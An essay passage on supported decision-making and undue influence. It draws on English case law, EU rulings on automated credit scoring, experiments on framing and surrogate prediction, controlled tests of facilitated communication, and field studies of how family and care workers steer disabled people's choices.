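The classic English statement about free will comes from *Hall v Hall*, a case about the making of a will. Sir James Wilde said that a testator "may be led but not driven". People may appeal to the testator's affection, gratitude or pity, but they may not apply pressure that will "overpower the volition without convincing the judgment".

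Wilde's test concerns the effect of the pressure, so words that are harmless to one person can put undue pressure on another. In the later *Edwards* case, the judge said that merely talking to a weak and ill person may tire them so much that they agree to anything for the sake of quiet.

*Re T* shows how hard this is to judge. T was pregnant and had given up the Jehovah's Witness faith, to which her mother still belonged. After being alone with her mother, T unexpectedly brought up blood transfusions and refused them. Her baby was stillborn, and T became unconscious. The first judge found that her mother had influenced her but not destroyed her will. The Court of Appeal found ample evidence of undue influence. Lord Donaldson pointed to T's weakened state, the strength of her mother's beliefs and the timing. He said the real question was whether a patient means what she says or is "merely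 saying it for a quiet life", to satisfy someone else, or because she can no longer think for herself.

T's mother presumably acted in good faith, so good intentions do not always excuse influence. But T was likely to die as a result, and judges apply the test more or less strictly depending on what is at stake. In *Mrs U*, a fertility clinic asked a man to withdraw his consent to his wife using his frozen sperm after his death. He did, and died suddenly soon afterwards. His widow argued that the clinic had unduly influenced him. The Court of Appeal rejected her claim and said courts should be slow to find undue influence where so much depends on written consent.

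Anna's persuasion would count as undue influence under Lord Donaldson's test if Tom gave in because he was tired of the subject, but not if he came to agree with her. The two cases look the same from outside, and after a fortnight Tom may not be sure himself which happened. A court would also have little reason to look closely at a savings account.

Craigie cites a Court of Protection case that shows how much influence the law can tolerate. A 22-year-old man with physical and intellectual disabilities said that he did not want to stay at a residential rehabilitation centre. The court found that his mother's influence was pervasive but that his wishes were still his own, and it gave them legal weight.

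This view has some merit. Most people's wishes owe a great deal to their parents, and nobody overrides a man's religion or choice of career for that reason. The fourth test suggested earlier is whether an equally able supporter with other views would have changed the outcome. It is difficult to apply to a mother who has shaped her son for 22 years, because with a different mother he would in some ways have been a different man. It is much easier to apply to a supporter who arrives for a week, because we can imagine the same man with a different supporter.

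On the other hand, the young man may never have been able to disagree with his mother. Craigie also discusses *London Borough of Brent and NB*, which may be the same case, since it too concerned a young man whose mother strongly opposed a residential rehabilitation placement. She told an expert, "we are one opinion". The expert thought that the young man could not conceive of being separate from her, and so could not properly weigh going away. The court accepted that he was unable or unwilling to express views different from hers. It held that he lacked capacity because of a brain injury, and so avoided deciding whether one person's influence can take away another's capacity.

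If the two are one case, the findings contradict each other less than they seem to. An English court that decides for someone in his best interests must still consider his wishes, so it has to know whether they are his own, which they can be even if he lacks the authority to act on them.

#### Transactions that need explaining

Undue influence is hard to prove because it usually happens in private. Under *Etridge*, the leading case, a court can therefore presume it if one person had ascendancy over another and the transaction "calls for an explanation", meaning that ordinary motives such as friendship or charity don't easily explain it. Whoever wants the transaction to stand must then show that nobody abused the relationship, typically by proving that the weaker party had independent legal advice. In some relationships, such as those between parent and child or doctor and patient, the law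 assumes influence automatically.

Craigie thinks that the relationship between a supporter and a supported person would qualify almost by definition, since it involves trust and dependence. The outcome would then depend on whether the decision needs explaining. If Tom had given his £2,000 to Anna, the gift would need explaining. Opening a savings account in his own name does not, because many people do so without any pressure. Under this model, well-meant pressure is the least likely to be examined, since the wiser a choice is, the less anyone asks how it was made.

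The model also exposes supported people to extra scrutiny when they take risks. If Anna had encouraged Tom to follow the band, a court might have asked why he was emptying his savings and required him to get independent advice. A man without a supporter could have spent the same money without explaining himself.

What counts as normal depends on the society as well as the transaction. Craigie draws on the legal scholar Mindy Chen-Wishart's discussion of adult children who guarantee their parents' debts. A court is unlikely to find such a guarantee suspicious where people highly value deference to parents. By the same reasoning, a society that expects disabled people to follow their families' advice might find nothing odd in Tom's obedience.

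#### Incapacity and vulnerability

In *Re A*, a woman with a learning disability stopped using contraception under pressure from her husband. The court held that she lacked mental capacity because the pressure had left her unable to weigh the arguments for and against contraception. Craigie objects that this blames the woman's mind for a problem between her and her husband.

It would also do Tom little good. If he can still explain what he would gain and lose by going on tour, he has capacity and his decision stands. If he cannot, somebody else makes the choice under the Mental Capacity Act. That person must act in his best interests and may well leave the money in the savings account.

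The High Court can also protect adults who have capacity under the Act but whom it considers vulnerable. Mr Meyers, an elderly man, wanted to keep living with his son. The court found no evidence that the son had forced him, but described the son's influence as "insidious and pervasive" and their relationship as enmeshed. It held that Mr Meyers could not make this decision freely. The judge called the influence "malign in its effect if not its intention", so the court might have ruled the same way even if the son had meant well. But the harm to Mr Meyers evidently influenced the ruling, and Anna has done Tom no harm that a judge would recognise.

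#### Keeping the discussion open

Craigie's own proposal adapts Philip Pettit's account of freedom in decision-making. Under this proposal, influence is undue if it limits the person's ability to respond to features the options already had, or what the person and the supporter can say to each other about them. Anna may tell Tom that boilers fail and that touring is expensive, but she must not offer to cook for him if he saves the money, or sulk if he doesn't, because those would be new considerations. Even an uninvited "If I were you" might be undue if it discourages Tom from thinking aloud.

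This comes closest to describing what is wrong with kindly pressure. It doesn't require bad intentions, a bad outcome or a defect in Tom's mind. It would also apply to John if he hid the option of waiting, because Jane could not then respond to a real feature of her situation.

The law still lets some pressure through. Suppose Anna never gives advice and only asks questions. She asks Tom what he will do if the boiler breaks in January, and how he felt the last time he ran out of money. Each question is relevant to the choice, and Tom may answer as he likes. But she never asks what it would be like to stand in the front row. A court would need a record of the whole fortnight to notice the pattern, and would then have to decide how much enthusiasm for the band a fair supporter should have shown.

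Craigie also sees the opposite danger, that the model might let courts cancel supported decisions too easily. If an unwanted opinion from Anna could undo Tom's contract, a cautious bank might prefer not to deal with people who have supporters. She regards her proposal, the will-based model and the inference-based model as the three that might suit support, and leaves the choice between them to policy-makers.

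### Bad support and invalid decisions

English law treats some influence as improper without treating the resulting decision as invalid. The official code of practice for the Mental Capacity Act warns supporters against "seeking to influence the person's decision". It cites *Re T* and *Etridge* as authorities, but, as Craigie points out, neither case forbids merely seeking to influence someone. The code sets a standard for supporters' conduct, while the cases establish when a court will set a decision aside. Anna may have fallen below the code's standard even though Tom's savings account is valid.

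This arrangement is sensible, and it somewhat weakens the collapse argument. According to that argument, the line collapses because nobody can find the single point at which John stops helping and starts deciding. But a legal system can draw the line in different places for different purposes. It can train or replace a supporter who pushes too hard, and cancel the decision only in the worst cases. For example, Jane's refusal of the drug could stand even if a nurse told John to let her speak for herself next time.

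Guidance writers disagree about what good support is, however. Scope, a disability organisation in Victoria, tells support workers to stay neutral and to find someone else if they can't avoid influencing a decision. People First in Scotland says good support will challenge the person. Anna's questions might therefore count as good support under People First's guidance but breach neutrality under Scope's. Craigie argues that no definition of undue influence can settle this, because the answer depends on which freedom matters most. Tom needs protection from his sister if his family is the main threat to his independence, but from the courts if the main threat is the state.

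### When a score becomes the decision

In each of these cases, an adviser influenced someone's decision about their own life. Data protection law deals with institutions that make decisions about other people, and it has had to settle when a machine's advice to an institution amounts to the decision itself. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them.

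SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender turned down an applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had worked out the score, it gave only a general account and called the details a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

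In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always leads the lender to refuse the loan.

This appears to endorse the collapse argument's fifth premise, that whoever supplies most of a decision's content makes it. SCHUFA had no authority over the loan, and the lender could have ignored the score but never did, much as the financial adviser's client never rejected his advice. By analogy, the adviser has been making the decisions about the client's pension for ten years.

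The court's reasons do not support such a general conclusion. The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would have owed the applicant no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how the score worked. Calling the score a decision put the duty to explain on the company that could fulfil it. That is a good reason for assigning the duty to SCHUFA, but it does not establish who really decided.

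The court clarified part of that duty in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. An Austrian woman had been refused a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles used on her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

Under *SCHUFA*, a lender must do more than have an employee pass on the score if the decision is to count as its own. European data protection authorities had already said in their 2018 guidelines that token human involvement is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying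 that test must consider the extent to which profiling produced the decision.

These rules require more than a human having the last word. A bank clerk who is allowed to reject a score, knows how to, and considers the applicant's circumstances is deciding with a machine's help. A clerk who approves every score in four seconds is not, even if the job description makes the clerk responsible for the decision. An inspector could distinguish the two by checking how long each review took, what the clerk looked at, and how often the clerk disagreed with the score. These records would not settle every case, because a clerk may have good reasons for almost always agreeing with a reliable score.

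The rules fit less well when people use software to decide about their own lives. A woman who always takes the flat her assistant ranks first supplies the human involvement herself. She has full authority to choose another flat, but she may lack the information that would give her a reason to. A rule designed to protect applicants from an indifferent bank does not help her when the risk comes from her own trust in the assistant.

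The British Act also lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. If a minister declared that a four-second review was enough, banks and courts could easily apply that line, even though the clerk would not have read the file.

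## Experiments on framing, interpreting and speaking for others

Experiments can measure how much of an outcome comes from the helper, which is hard to do in court, where a judge sees a decision only once, after somebody has made it. Experimenters can give hundreds of people the same choice and change only what the helper says or knows. They have done this with helpers who describe options, guess what a relative wants or speak on another person's behalf.

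### Describing the same facts in two ways

McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Surgery kills some patients at once but leaves more alive after five years than radiation does. Some participants read how many patients live, and others how many die. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, give the figures and the result.

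| Wording | Surgery, per 100 patients | Radiation, per 100 patients | Chose radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 90 live through treatment, 68 are alive after one year, 34 after five | 100 live through treatment, 77 are alive after one year, 22 after five | 18% |
| Death | 10 die during or soon after treatment, 32 by the end of one year, 66 by the end of five | None die during treatment, 23 by the end of one year, 78 by the end of five | 44% |

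Both rows contain the same statistics. Tversky and Kahneman think that cutting the immediate risk of death from 10% to zero seems to people a bigger gain than raising survival from 90% to 100%. The framing affected the doctors as much as the patients. McNeil and colleagues also found that naming the two treatments, rather than leaving them unlabelled, made surgery more attractive.

The result supports the collapse argument's premise that every way of presenting options favours some of them, and it gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If neither wording pushed anyone away from the treatment it favoured, 18% of people would have picked radiation under either wording, and 56% would have picked surgery under either. The other 26% would have taken whichever treatment the wording favoured. A doctor who preferred radiation could have steered that quarter towards it by talking about deaths,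 without saying anything false. Each person read only one version, so nobody, including the people themselves, could tell who was in that quarter.

Later research has mostly used a puzzle about an epidemic that threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the original experiment, about three quarters of the people who read this description chose the certain option, but about three quarters of those who read about the same programmes in terms of deaths chose the gamble. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, reports a smaller shift across more than 40 such studies, in which 63% chose the certain option when they read about lives saved and 41% when they read about deaths. The effect has held up well in large replications, including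 a survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries.

Wording seems to matter much less in messages meant to persuade people to do something, such as "screening prolongs life" versus "skipping screening shortens life". Kühberger calls the evidence for this kind of framing weak at best. A Cochrane review of 35 studies, with 16,342 people, concluded that framing may have little if any effect on health consumers. The review also covered plain descriptions of survival and mortality, and the people in the lung cancer experiment were only imagining that they were ill, so the result of that experiment may not carry over to every medical choice.

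A helper has other ways to influence a choice. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed 101 studies of how people respond to medical probabilities. Suppose 30% of patients on one drug have problems and 15% on another. People are more inclined to act if they hear that the second drug halves the risk than if they hear the two percentages. Anecdotes and information about what others chose also change what people intend to do. So John may affect Jane's answer more by telling her about a neighbour who had a bleed in the brain than by reordering the doctor's list.

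One remedy for framing effects is to give both descriptions. Kühberger cites an experiment in which people read that 200 would be saved and 400 would die, and the framing effect disappeared. But a balanced description does not always produce a result halfway between those of the positive and negative descriptions. The review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* includes an experiment in which negative wording made a more toxic but more effective treatment less attractive than either positive or mixed wording did.

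The same review describes a study in which people chose between surgery and radiation. The positive wording made them more likely to choose surgery if they relied on the figures they were given instead of their own experience. This fits the earlier suggestion that framing mostly affects people who have no firm view.

Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychology of Framing*, agree that nobody can communicate without framing, but regard framing effects as a sensible response to messages that carry different information. A patient whose doctor talks about deaths may reasonably conclude that the doctor is worried, and so take advice the doctor may not have meant to give. Flusberg and colleagues add that people can always reframe an issue for themselves. To do that, Jane would have to remember the figure of 90 survivors long enough to turn it into ten deaths.

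### Guessing what a relative would choose

Researchers can check a relative's guess if the patient can still answer. They describe an illness and a treatment, ask the patient whether he would want the treatment, and separately ask his relative to predict his answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role, or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

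An overall score of 68% cannot show how much relatives know about the particular patient they speak for, because they could score about as high without knowing anything about that patient. Suppose that 70% of patients want a certain treatment and that 70% of their relatives would want it for themselves. Relatives who knew nothing about the patients and reported their own wishes would be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they said yes for every patient, they would be right 70% of the time.

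Fagerlin, Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments*, asked surrogates to predict another person's wishes and to give their own. In one study, 60 students predicted a parent's wishes, and in another, 361 elderly outpatients took part with the surrogates they had chosen. The predictions were closer to what the surrogates wanted for themselves than to what the other person wanted. Most of the mistakes came from surrogates who wrongly assumed that the other person agreed with them.

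Projection has some merit. In the same studies, surrogates who assumed agreement were right more often than those who predicted the opposite of their own wish. After forty years of marriage, John and Jane probably agree about a good deal. But when they differ, John's wrong guess is likely to feel as convincing to him as a right one.

This is good evidence for the collapse argument's premise that supporters supply part of the content of unclear wishes, even when they try hard not to. But the surrogates in these studies had to guess alone, as a substitute does under the standard of substituted judgment. A supporter can put the guess to the person and see how they respond. If John says, "I think you'd hate the drip," and Jane says she wouldn't mind it, his projection has done no harm. The figures apply best to people like Steve, who cannot correct anyone's account of how he weighs a longer life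 against eating.

The patient's own answer is also a less reliable standard than it looks, because the question is hypothetical and the lung cancer experiment suggests that he might have answered differently if it had been worded differently. A surrogate whom researchers mark as wrong may have known the patient well and failed only to predict how the wording would affect his answer.

### Facilitated communication and the two-picture test

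The controversy over facilitated communication, which Wasserman and McMahan brought up when discussing surrogates, provides much stronger evidence about speaking for others. A facilitator holds the hand, wrist or arm of someone who speaks little or not at all while that person points to letters on a keyboard. The facilitator is supposed to steady the hand without steering it. Rosemary Crossley pioneered the method in Australia, and Douglas Biklen introduced it to the United States in 1990. With a facilitator's help, people who had never shown any sign that they could read began to produce full sentences.

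*Authorship in Facilitated Communication* (Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, 2014) reports that parents and teachers were suspicious early on, because the writing was so advanced and because people could type only with certain helpers. Biklen and his colleagues replied in 1991 that the typists made their own characteristic spelling mistakes, used unusual phrases and sometimes reported things the facilitator did not know. Saloviita and colleagues answer that the odd spellings and phrases may result from the typing method, and that such reports remain anecdotes unless somebody controls what the typist and the facilitator each know.

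*Controlled Studies*, a page on a website critical of facilitated communication, describes a case that Calculator and Hatch investigated in 1995. Messages typed with two facilitators accused a father of sexually abusing his disabled son. The father had to leave home and could not see his son for six months. When the researchers tested the son, he answered correctly only when the facilitator knew the answer, and they concluded that he lacked the communication skills to make the accusation.

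Controlling who knows what is simple in principle. Suppose an experimenter puts a screen between the typist and the facilitator, then shows the typist a cup and the facilitator a hat. If the pair types "cup", the word must have come from the typist, and if they type "hat", it came from the facilitator.

Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues tested facilitated communication in 1993 at an institutional autism programme, with nine facilitators and the 12 residents who were best at it. According to the summary in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*, the residents had to name pictures of familiar objects. They typed alone, with a facilitator who had not seen the picture, or with a facilitator who was shown either the same picture or a different one at the same time. The residents could not do the task without the facilitators' help. When the pictures differed, the only correct labels were for the pictures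 the facilitators had seen.

Showing the facilitator a different picture is a better test than showing them nothing. If a typist fails when the facilitator has seen nothing, the typist may be nervous, tired or unwilling. None of these would explain why the typist's finger spelled the name of an object that only the facilitator had seen.

### How a helper can write without noticing

Most facilitators seem to have been sincere. *Clever hands* (Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, 2003) reports five experiments on how someone can write a message and believe it came from another person. As *Controlled Studies* describes them, 64 students in the first experiment were told to answer questions at random, whether or not they knew the answers. They still answered easy questions correctly more often than chance would predict, and were only partly aware of it. In the second experiment, money did not help people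 answer more randomly.

In the third experiment, the researchers told participants to act as facilitators and read the answers from a partner's muscle movements. The partner was working for the researchers and had not heard the questions. Participants still produced correct answers to the easy questions, and reported that the partner had influenced the answers considerably. Those who believed in facilitated communication gave the partner more of the credit. A videotape that presented the method favourably or unfavourably changed how much people believed in it.

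Kezuka (1997) used a strain gauge to measure the forces between a facilitator and a typist, and found that the facilitator gave physical cues around the correct key. Edelson and colleagues (1998) replaced the facilitator's hand with a mechanical support, a literal prosthesis that could not supply answers. Six autistic people scored above chance with an experienced facilitator, but none of them could type with the device. The human helpers had apparently succeeded by adding the answers, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that a human trustee can carry out someone's thinking without adding to it.

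These findings also make a supporter's testimony less useful. If a doctor asks John whether he has put words in Jane's mouth, his honest denial shows only that he did not notice doing so.

### Eleven children in Finland

Saloviita and colleagues studied every child who used facilitated communication in the only two schools in one Finnish city that used it regularly, because critics could say that the early experiments had happened to test the wrong people. Officials had diagnosed all 11 children as severely disabled, but school staff considered six of them intellectually normal or even superior because of what they typed.

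The researchers tried to make the tests feel ordinary. The schools chose their best facilitators, the schools' speech therapist ran the sessions, and the facilitators closed their eyes at the right moments instead of sitting behind a screen. The children typed the correct answer in 81 of 100 trials when the facilitator knew it, but gave 3 correct or partly correct answers in 190 trials when the facilitator did not.

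Many of the wrong answers came from what the facilitators had seen. In one task, each child saw a picture of a rabbit asleep in a cage, while the facilitator had read only the word "sleeps". No child typed anything about a rabbit or a cage. Three typed that a girl was sleeping, one of them adding that she was in bed at night, and a fourth typed only "sleeps". In a reading task, when the child and the facilitator had seen different words, the facilitator's word appeared in 35 of 72 answers.

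None of the children could type their own names while the facilitators kept their eyes closed. The speech therapist then quietly turned the keyboard face down. Two children turned it back over, but the others kept tapping the blank side as their facilitators guided them.

Two of the 11 could write single words by themselves, and facilitated communication made their writing worse. One girl looked at a picture of a teddy bear eating honey and typed "nallesyö hunajaa", Finnish for "teddy eats honey" with one space missing. When she typed with a facilitator during the same task, she produced only nonsense.

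The experiment had weaknesses. The facilitators could have peeped, and nobody independently checked that the therapist had followed the procedure. But peeping would have made the children look more successful, so it cannot explain why they failed.

### What defenders reply

Defenders of facilitated communication argue that formal tests make people anxious, and that some typists have trouble finding an exact word on demand. The Finnish study addressed the first objection reasonably well, since it used familiar people and rooms and the researchers saw little sign of anxiety. Some children resisted having their hands guided, but they often did so on normal school days too. As for word-finding, the researchers accepted approximate answers, and a child with this problem should have struggled just as much when the facilitator knew the answer.

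Another defence is that the typists have a movement disorder and need physical support to point. In the Finnish study, eight of the ten children tested could point without help to all ten pictures that the therapist named. Only the two who could already write passed the same test with letters. The others' difficulty seems to have been with reading, which physical support could not fix.

Some controlled studies have had positive results. In *Evidence of Literacy in Individuals Labeled with Mental Retardation* (Olney, 2001), nine people played a computer game in which they matched each word to one of four definitions while the facilitator could not see the screen. Guessing would give a score of about 25%. Four of the nine did significantly better, with best scores between 41% and 70%.

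Luck is unlikely to explain four successes out of nine, but other explanations are possible. Olney could see both the screen and the players, and accepts that accidental cues were possible. Players could stop whenever they liked, and games of fewer than ten questions did not count, so some poor results may have been excluded. The four successful players then answered ten questions each without a facilitator. Gary, who had shown some ability to read before the study, got five right, and Warren got three. Deb, who had scored 69% with support, got one, and Andrew, who had scored 57%, got none. Olney claims only limited evidence of literacy, which seems fair.

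*Critiques of Pro FC Articles*, on the same critical website, discusses other positive studies. Cardinal and colleagues (1996) found that some typists could pass on words from flash cards that the facilitator had not seen, especially after practice. The critics object that facilitators had helped design the test and could have guessed some of the words. Weiss and colleagues (1996) reported that a boy answered questions about stories his facilitator had not heard. But the facilitator had learned some of the questions and information in a session before the final test. The researchers also left out trials in which the facilitator and the boy had different information.

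Jaswal and colleagues (2020) later studied a related method in which the helper holds up a board of letters and does not touch the typist. They tracked the eyes of nine autistic people, who usually looked at a letter about half a second before pointing to it. This is evidence that the typists were aiming at the letters, but weaker evidence that they had chosen the words, because the helper knew the questions and could have moved the board. The critics say nobody has published a two-picture test of a closely related method, in which the helper also holds the board.

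Pat Mirenda, a specialist in communication aids, once described several people as having learned to type independently after using facilitated communication. In 2014 she wrote that her wish to advocate for them had biased how she interpreted videotapes of them, and that subtle prompting was a more plausible explanation for their typing.

Experiments cannot prove that no facilitated message has ever come from the typist. Defenders sometimes argue that people should presume competence, and ignoring someone who could speak only this way would be terrible. But trusting the method can silence people too, as it did the Finnish girl who typed better alone. After hearing the results, the special school gave up facilitated communication, while the other school kept using it.

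### What the picture test cannot check

The two-picture test works because the experimenter knows what the typist saw. But if Steve's facilitator types that Steve does not want a feeding tube, there is no picture to compare the message with.

The test is still useful as a screen. If a pair cannot name a ball unless the facilitator has seen it, there is no reason to accept their typed refusal of surgery. The test can also be adapted for a preference that mentions a fact. For example, a teacher could offer Charlie a trip to the swimming pool but tell his facilitator that the offer is a trip to a museum. If the pair types "I hate museums", the facilitator wrote it. A plain "no" would not show who wrote it, since either of them could have meant it.

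A researcher can test simple preferences without using language. Charlie could taste two drinks from identical cups, with a helper who does not know which is which. If he reaches for the same drink day after day, even when the cups change places, the preference is his. This works for things a person can try in an afternoon, but Steve cannot try living several years longer without eating, and Jane cannot try the slightly better year that the drug might bring.

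Passing the test would not rule out other kinds of influence. The people who chose radiation after reading about deaths gave their own answers, and nobody held their hands as they did so. T, the pregnant woman who refused a blood transfusion after being alone with her mother, could have named any picture a doctor showed her. That would have confirmed that she was speaking for herself, but the Court of Appeal would still have had to decide whether her mother had overborne her will.

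## What field studies of supporters found

Nobody else heard what T's mother said when they were alone, so the judges had to infer it. Most support also happens in private, often over many years, so researchers mainly have to ask the people involved what goes on.

For a long time, few field studies looked at how supporters and the people they support make decisions. Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell (2013), in *A Viable Alternative to Guardianship?*, found "almost no evidence as to how decisions are actually made" in supported relationships. Some of the research they reviewed only counted legal arrangements. In Saskatchewan, for example, 30 of 446 applicants under a law on guardianship and co-decision-making asked for a co-decision-maker, and more than 90% asked for a guardian. Kohn and her co-authors thought support might empower people but might also make them more vulnerable to manipulation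 and coercion.

Researchers have since published much more. *Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making in the lives of adults* (Casey, Trayer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 81 papers on people with intellectual disabilities. Of these, 69 were purely qualitative, and only 11 dealt explicitly with supported decision-making. The papers contain plenty about how people experience support but little about specific methods of giving it.

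### Parents with a plan

A mother in Victoria, Australia, wants her daughter to move into a flat of her own one day, though she expects this to be at least five years away. A local estate agent delivers booklets with pictures of flats, and the daughter now looks through them and says that a flat looks nice and might be the one she should have. The mother calls this sowing seeds and admits that it sounds "very callous".

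For *Providing support for decision making to adults with intellectual disability* (2019), Bigby, Whiteside and Douglas interviewed 23 supporters, alone or in focus groups. Eleven were parents and twelve worked in disability services. Most of the people they supported probably had a mild or moderate disability and could speak.

The parents tended to fit each decision into a vision of their child's whole life. One wanted her daughter to be working five days a week within ten years, "with or without" the daughter's input. Another thought everyone around the person should be clear about "what the end game is". Bigby, Whiteside and Douglas concluded that relatives may build these visions mainly by themselves, as Francis feared.

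The booklets may still be good support, since a woman can hardly want such a flat if she has never seen inside one. Craigie and colleagues describe an Australian model of good practice, the La Trobe framework, which recommends "introducing and nurturing the seeds of ideas". But the daughter would also need to see a shared house and to hear that she may stay where she is.

Some parents who employed their own support workers talked about removing workers who disagreed with their approach. Because such workers do not stay, it is harder to tell whether a supporter with different views would have changed the outcome.

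### When a supporter dislikes the choice

Another daughter in the same study wanted a holiday in Bali. Her parents were sure she would not enjoy it, because she disliked heat, beaches, animals and spicy food. Her mother told her that they would visit a monkey forest, see an elephant, eat out a lot and have spicy food, and go to the beach. The daughter decided not to go.

All of this was relevant, and anyone who knew her well would have mentioned some of it. But her parents had decided on the answer before they spoke. The list, as her mother remembered it, consisted almost entirely of things their daughter disliked and left out whatever had made her want to go.

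Other parents steered more heavily. One said the family had presented information "in such a way that we knew what decision she would make". When a 50-year-old man asked when he could marry his 32-year-old fiancée, her mother suggested waiting until she was 50 too.

Parents sometimes openly overruled their children when health was at risk. One woman refused to have her pacemaker battery replaced because the appointment clashed with a sausage sizzle at work. Her mother warned her that she could drop dead, and when she still objected, said, "I'm your mother and you'll do as you're told". The mother substituted her own decision for her daughter's, and the daughter almost certainly knew it. The woman who gave up Bali probably thinks she made her own decision, and perhaps she did.

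Support workers put more weight on neutrality. One had noticed that a man had switched to the same coffee the worker drank. Another avoided calling a decision "fantastic" because the person would then know which choice had pleased the worker. A third supported a 20-year-old woman with epilepsy who had recently fallen and hit her head. The woman wanted her space, and the worker did not hover beside her, although her mother wanted staff "glued" to her.

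But workers also overrode people when they thought the danger was too great, partly because they feared ending up in a coroner's court. One spoke of using diplomacy with parents while "still getting the client to where they need to be", which suggests that the worker also had an outcome in mind. Unlike parents, workers mentioned limits to their role. One refused to support a decision about a hysterectomy and brought in her manager, an independent advocate and eventually a tribunal.

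People sometimes come to like what they were pressured to do. Casey and colleagues describe a Canadian support worker who kept taking a reluctant client swimming. A doctor had advised it, and the worker knew that the client usually resisted new things but grew to enjoy them. The worker was right about the client, who came to enjoy swimming, but the early visits were still the worker's decision.

### Blue shower gel

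Professionals in England and Wales described subtler methods in *Supported Decision-Making from Theory to Practice* (Harding and Taşcıoğlu, 2018). The paper draws on interviews with 25 care professionals, 6 supporters and 15 people with intellectual disabilities, a term that here includes brain injury and dementia.

Adrian, who manages care for people with brain injuries, had a client who wanted to shower but had trouble getting round to it. He put it off when staff asked whether it was time, and argued when they told him he had to. So they stood near the bathroom and, as he passed, asked whether he wanted green or blue shower gel. He said "blue" and went in.

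The question about gel assumes that the man will shower, so his answer is not a decision to shower. If he had said at a calmer moment that he wanted to keep clean, the staff were helping him carry out his own decision, but if only they wanted him clean, they were managing him. Adrian says the shower met the man's own goals, but the man does not give his own account.

Julia, a care home manager, supports a man who says no to every question that begins "do you want", whether it is about a drink, food or going out. Staff now say "come on, let's do" something, and he joins in more often, though he still refuses when he really does not want to. The question sounds more neutral, but staff learn nothing from it about what he wants because his answer never changes. They may learn more from the pushier wording, provided that he can refuse it. Staff could check whether he is just obeying by using the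 same cheerful phrase to propose something they know he dislikes and seeing if he still joins in.

Harding and Taşcıoğlu accept that some of these stories involve persuasion "or even manipulation". They defend the shower gel as support because it served what the man wanted. They say the same of a seaside holiday that staff chose for a man who does not speak. He could not choose between pictures, but he will sit and stare in awe at a waterfall or a mountain. The staff had good evidence of what he enjoys, but they still chose the holiday, and calling the decision his hides that.

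The study's main finding, which bears more directly on the collapse argument, was that people got plenty of support with decisions about food, clothes and activities, but less as decisions became harder. Front-line staff passed questions about money, medical treatment and wills up to managers, and somebody else often made the decision in the person's best interests. The disabled people had asked for more help with making such decisions themselves. One man, Gareth, took his personal assistant to the doctor to make sure he understood what he was taking and how much.

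Here control often began because the help stopped, whereas the collapse argument is that help grows until it becomes control. Julia said she would not know how to make a will herself, so she could hardly have helped a resident make one.

### Who is in the room

In *A Real Bucket of Worms* (2019), Sinclair, Gersbach and colleagues interviewed 25 people with mild or moderate dementia and 32 relatives in three Australian states. They held 21 of the 36 interviews with pairs and the other 15 with individuals.

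Some participants did not immediately see a difference between supported and substitute decision-making. The terms were probably new to them, and many described the difference well in their own words, so their initial difficulty is weak support for the collapse argument. Tony, who has dementia, said that his wife makes some decisions on his behalf and does him the courtesy of explaining what they are and why, so he knows that he is being told about these decisions rather than making them. David's partner narrows restaurants down to two or three that will suit him, and he is glad not to have to dismiss all the others. Nerium, who is 87, was relieved to hand many of her responsibilities to her daughter.

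Ruby was less comfortable, and worried that if she did not more or less follow her supporters' suggestions, they might tell her to do what she wanted "and then they leave". Lawyers and philosophers pay much attention to the person's power to dismiss a supporter, but a supporter can also leave, and someone who depends on him may give in to prevent it. This can happen even if the supporter never threatens to leave and doesn't know that the person is afraid of it.

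Chris, whose wife has dementia, used the phrase "a real bucket of worms". He could imagine a carer with a "mercenary viewpoint" arranging matters to suit himself. Many participants nevertheless disliked the idea of a supporter from outside the family. This reaction was especially common when a relative was present at the interview. David and Tony, who both saw value in an independent supporter, were interviewed alone.

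The pattern is consistent with some people being reluctant to ask for an outsider in front of the relative whom the outsider would watch, though people who come to an interview alone may also be more independent to begin with. Jane's doctor, who saw her glance at John before she answered, could speak to her alone.

Sinclair and colleagues favour a spectrum of help that changes as dementia progresses, but reject "total support", in which a supporter decides and the law treats the decision as the person's own. They call this a "legal fiction" that could excuse supporters who overstep their role. Once a person can no longer see herself as the one deciding, they would call the helper a representative, which at least makes it clear who is making the choice.

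### Coaching people with serious mental illness

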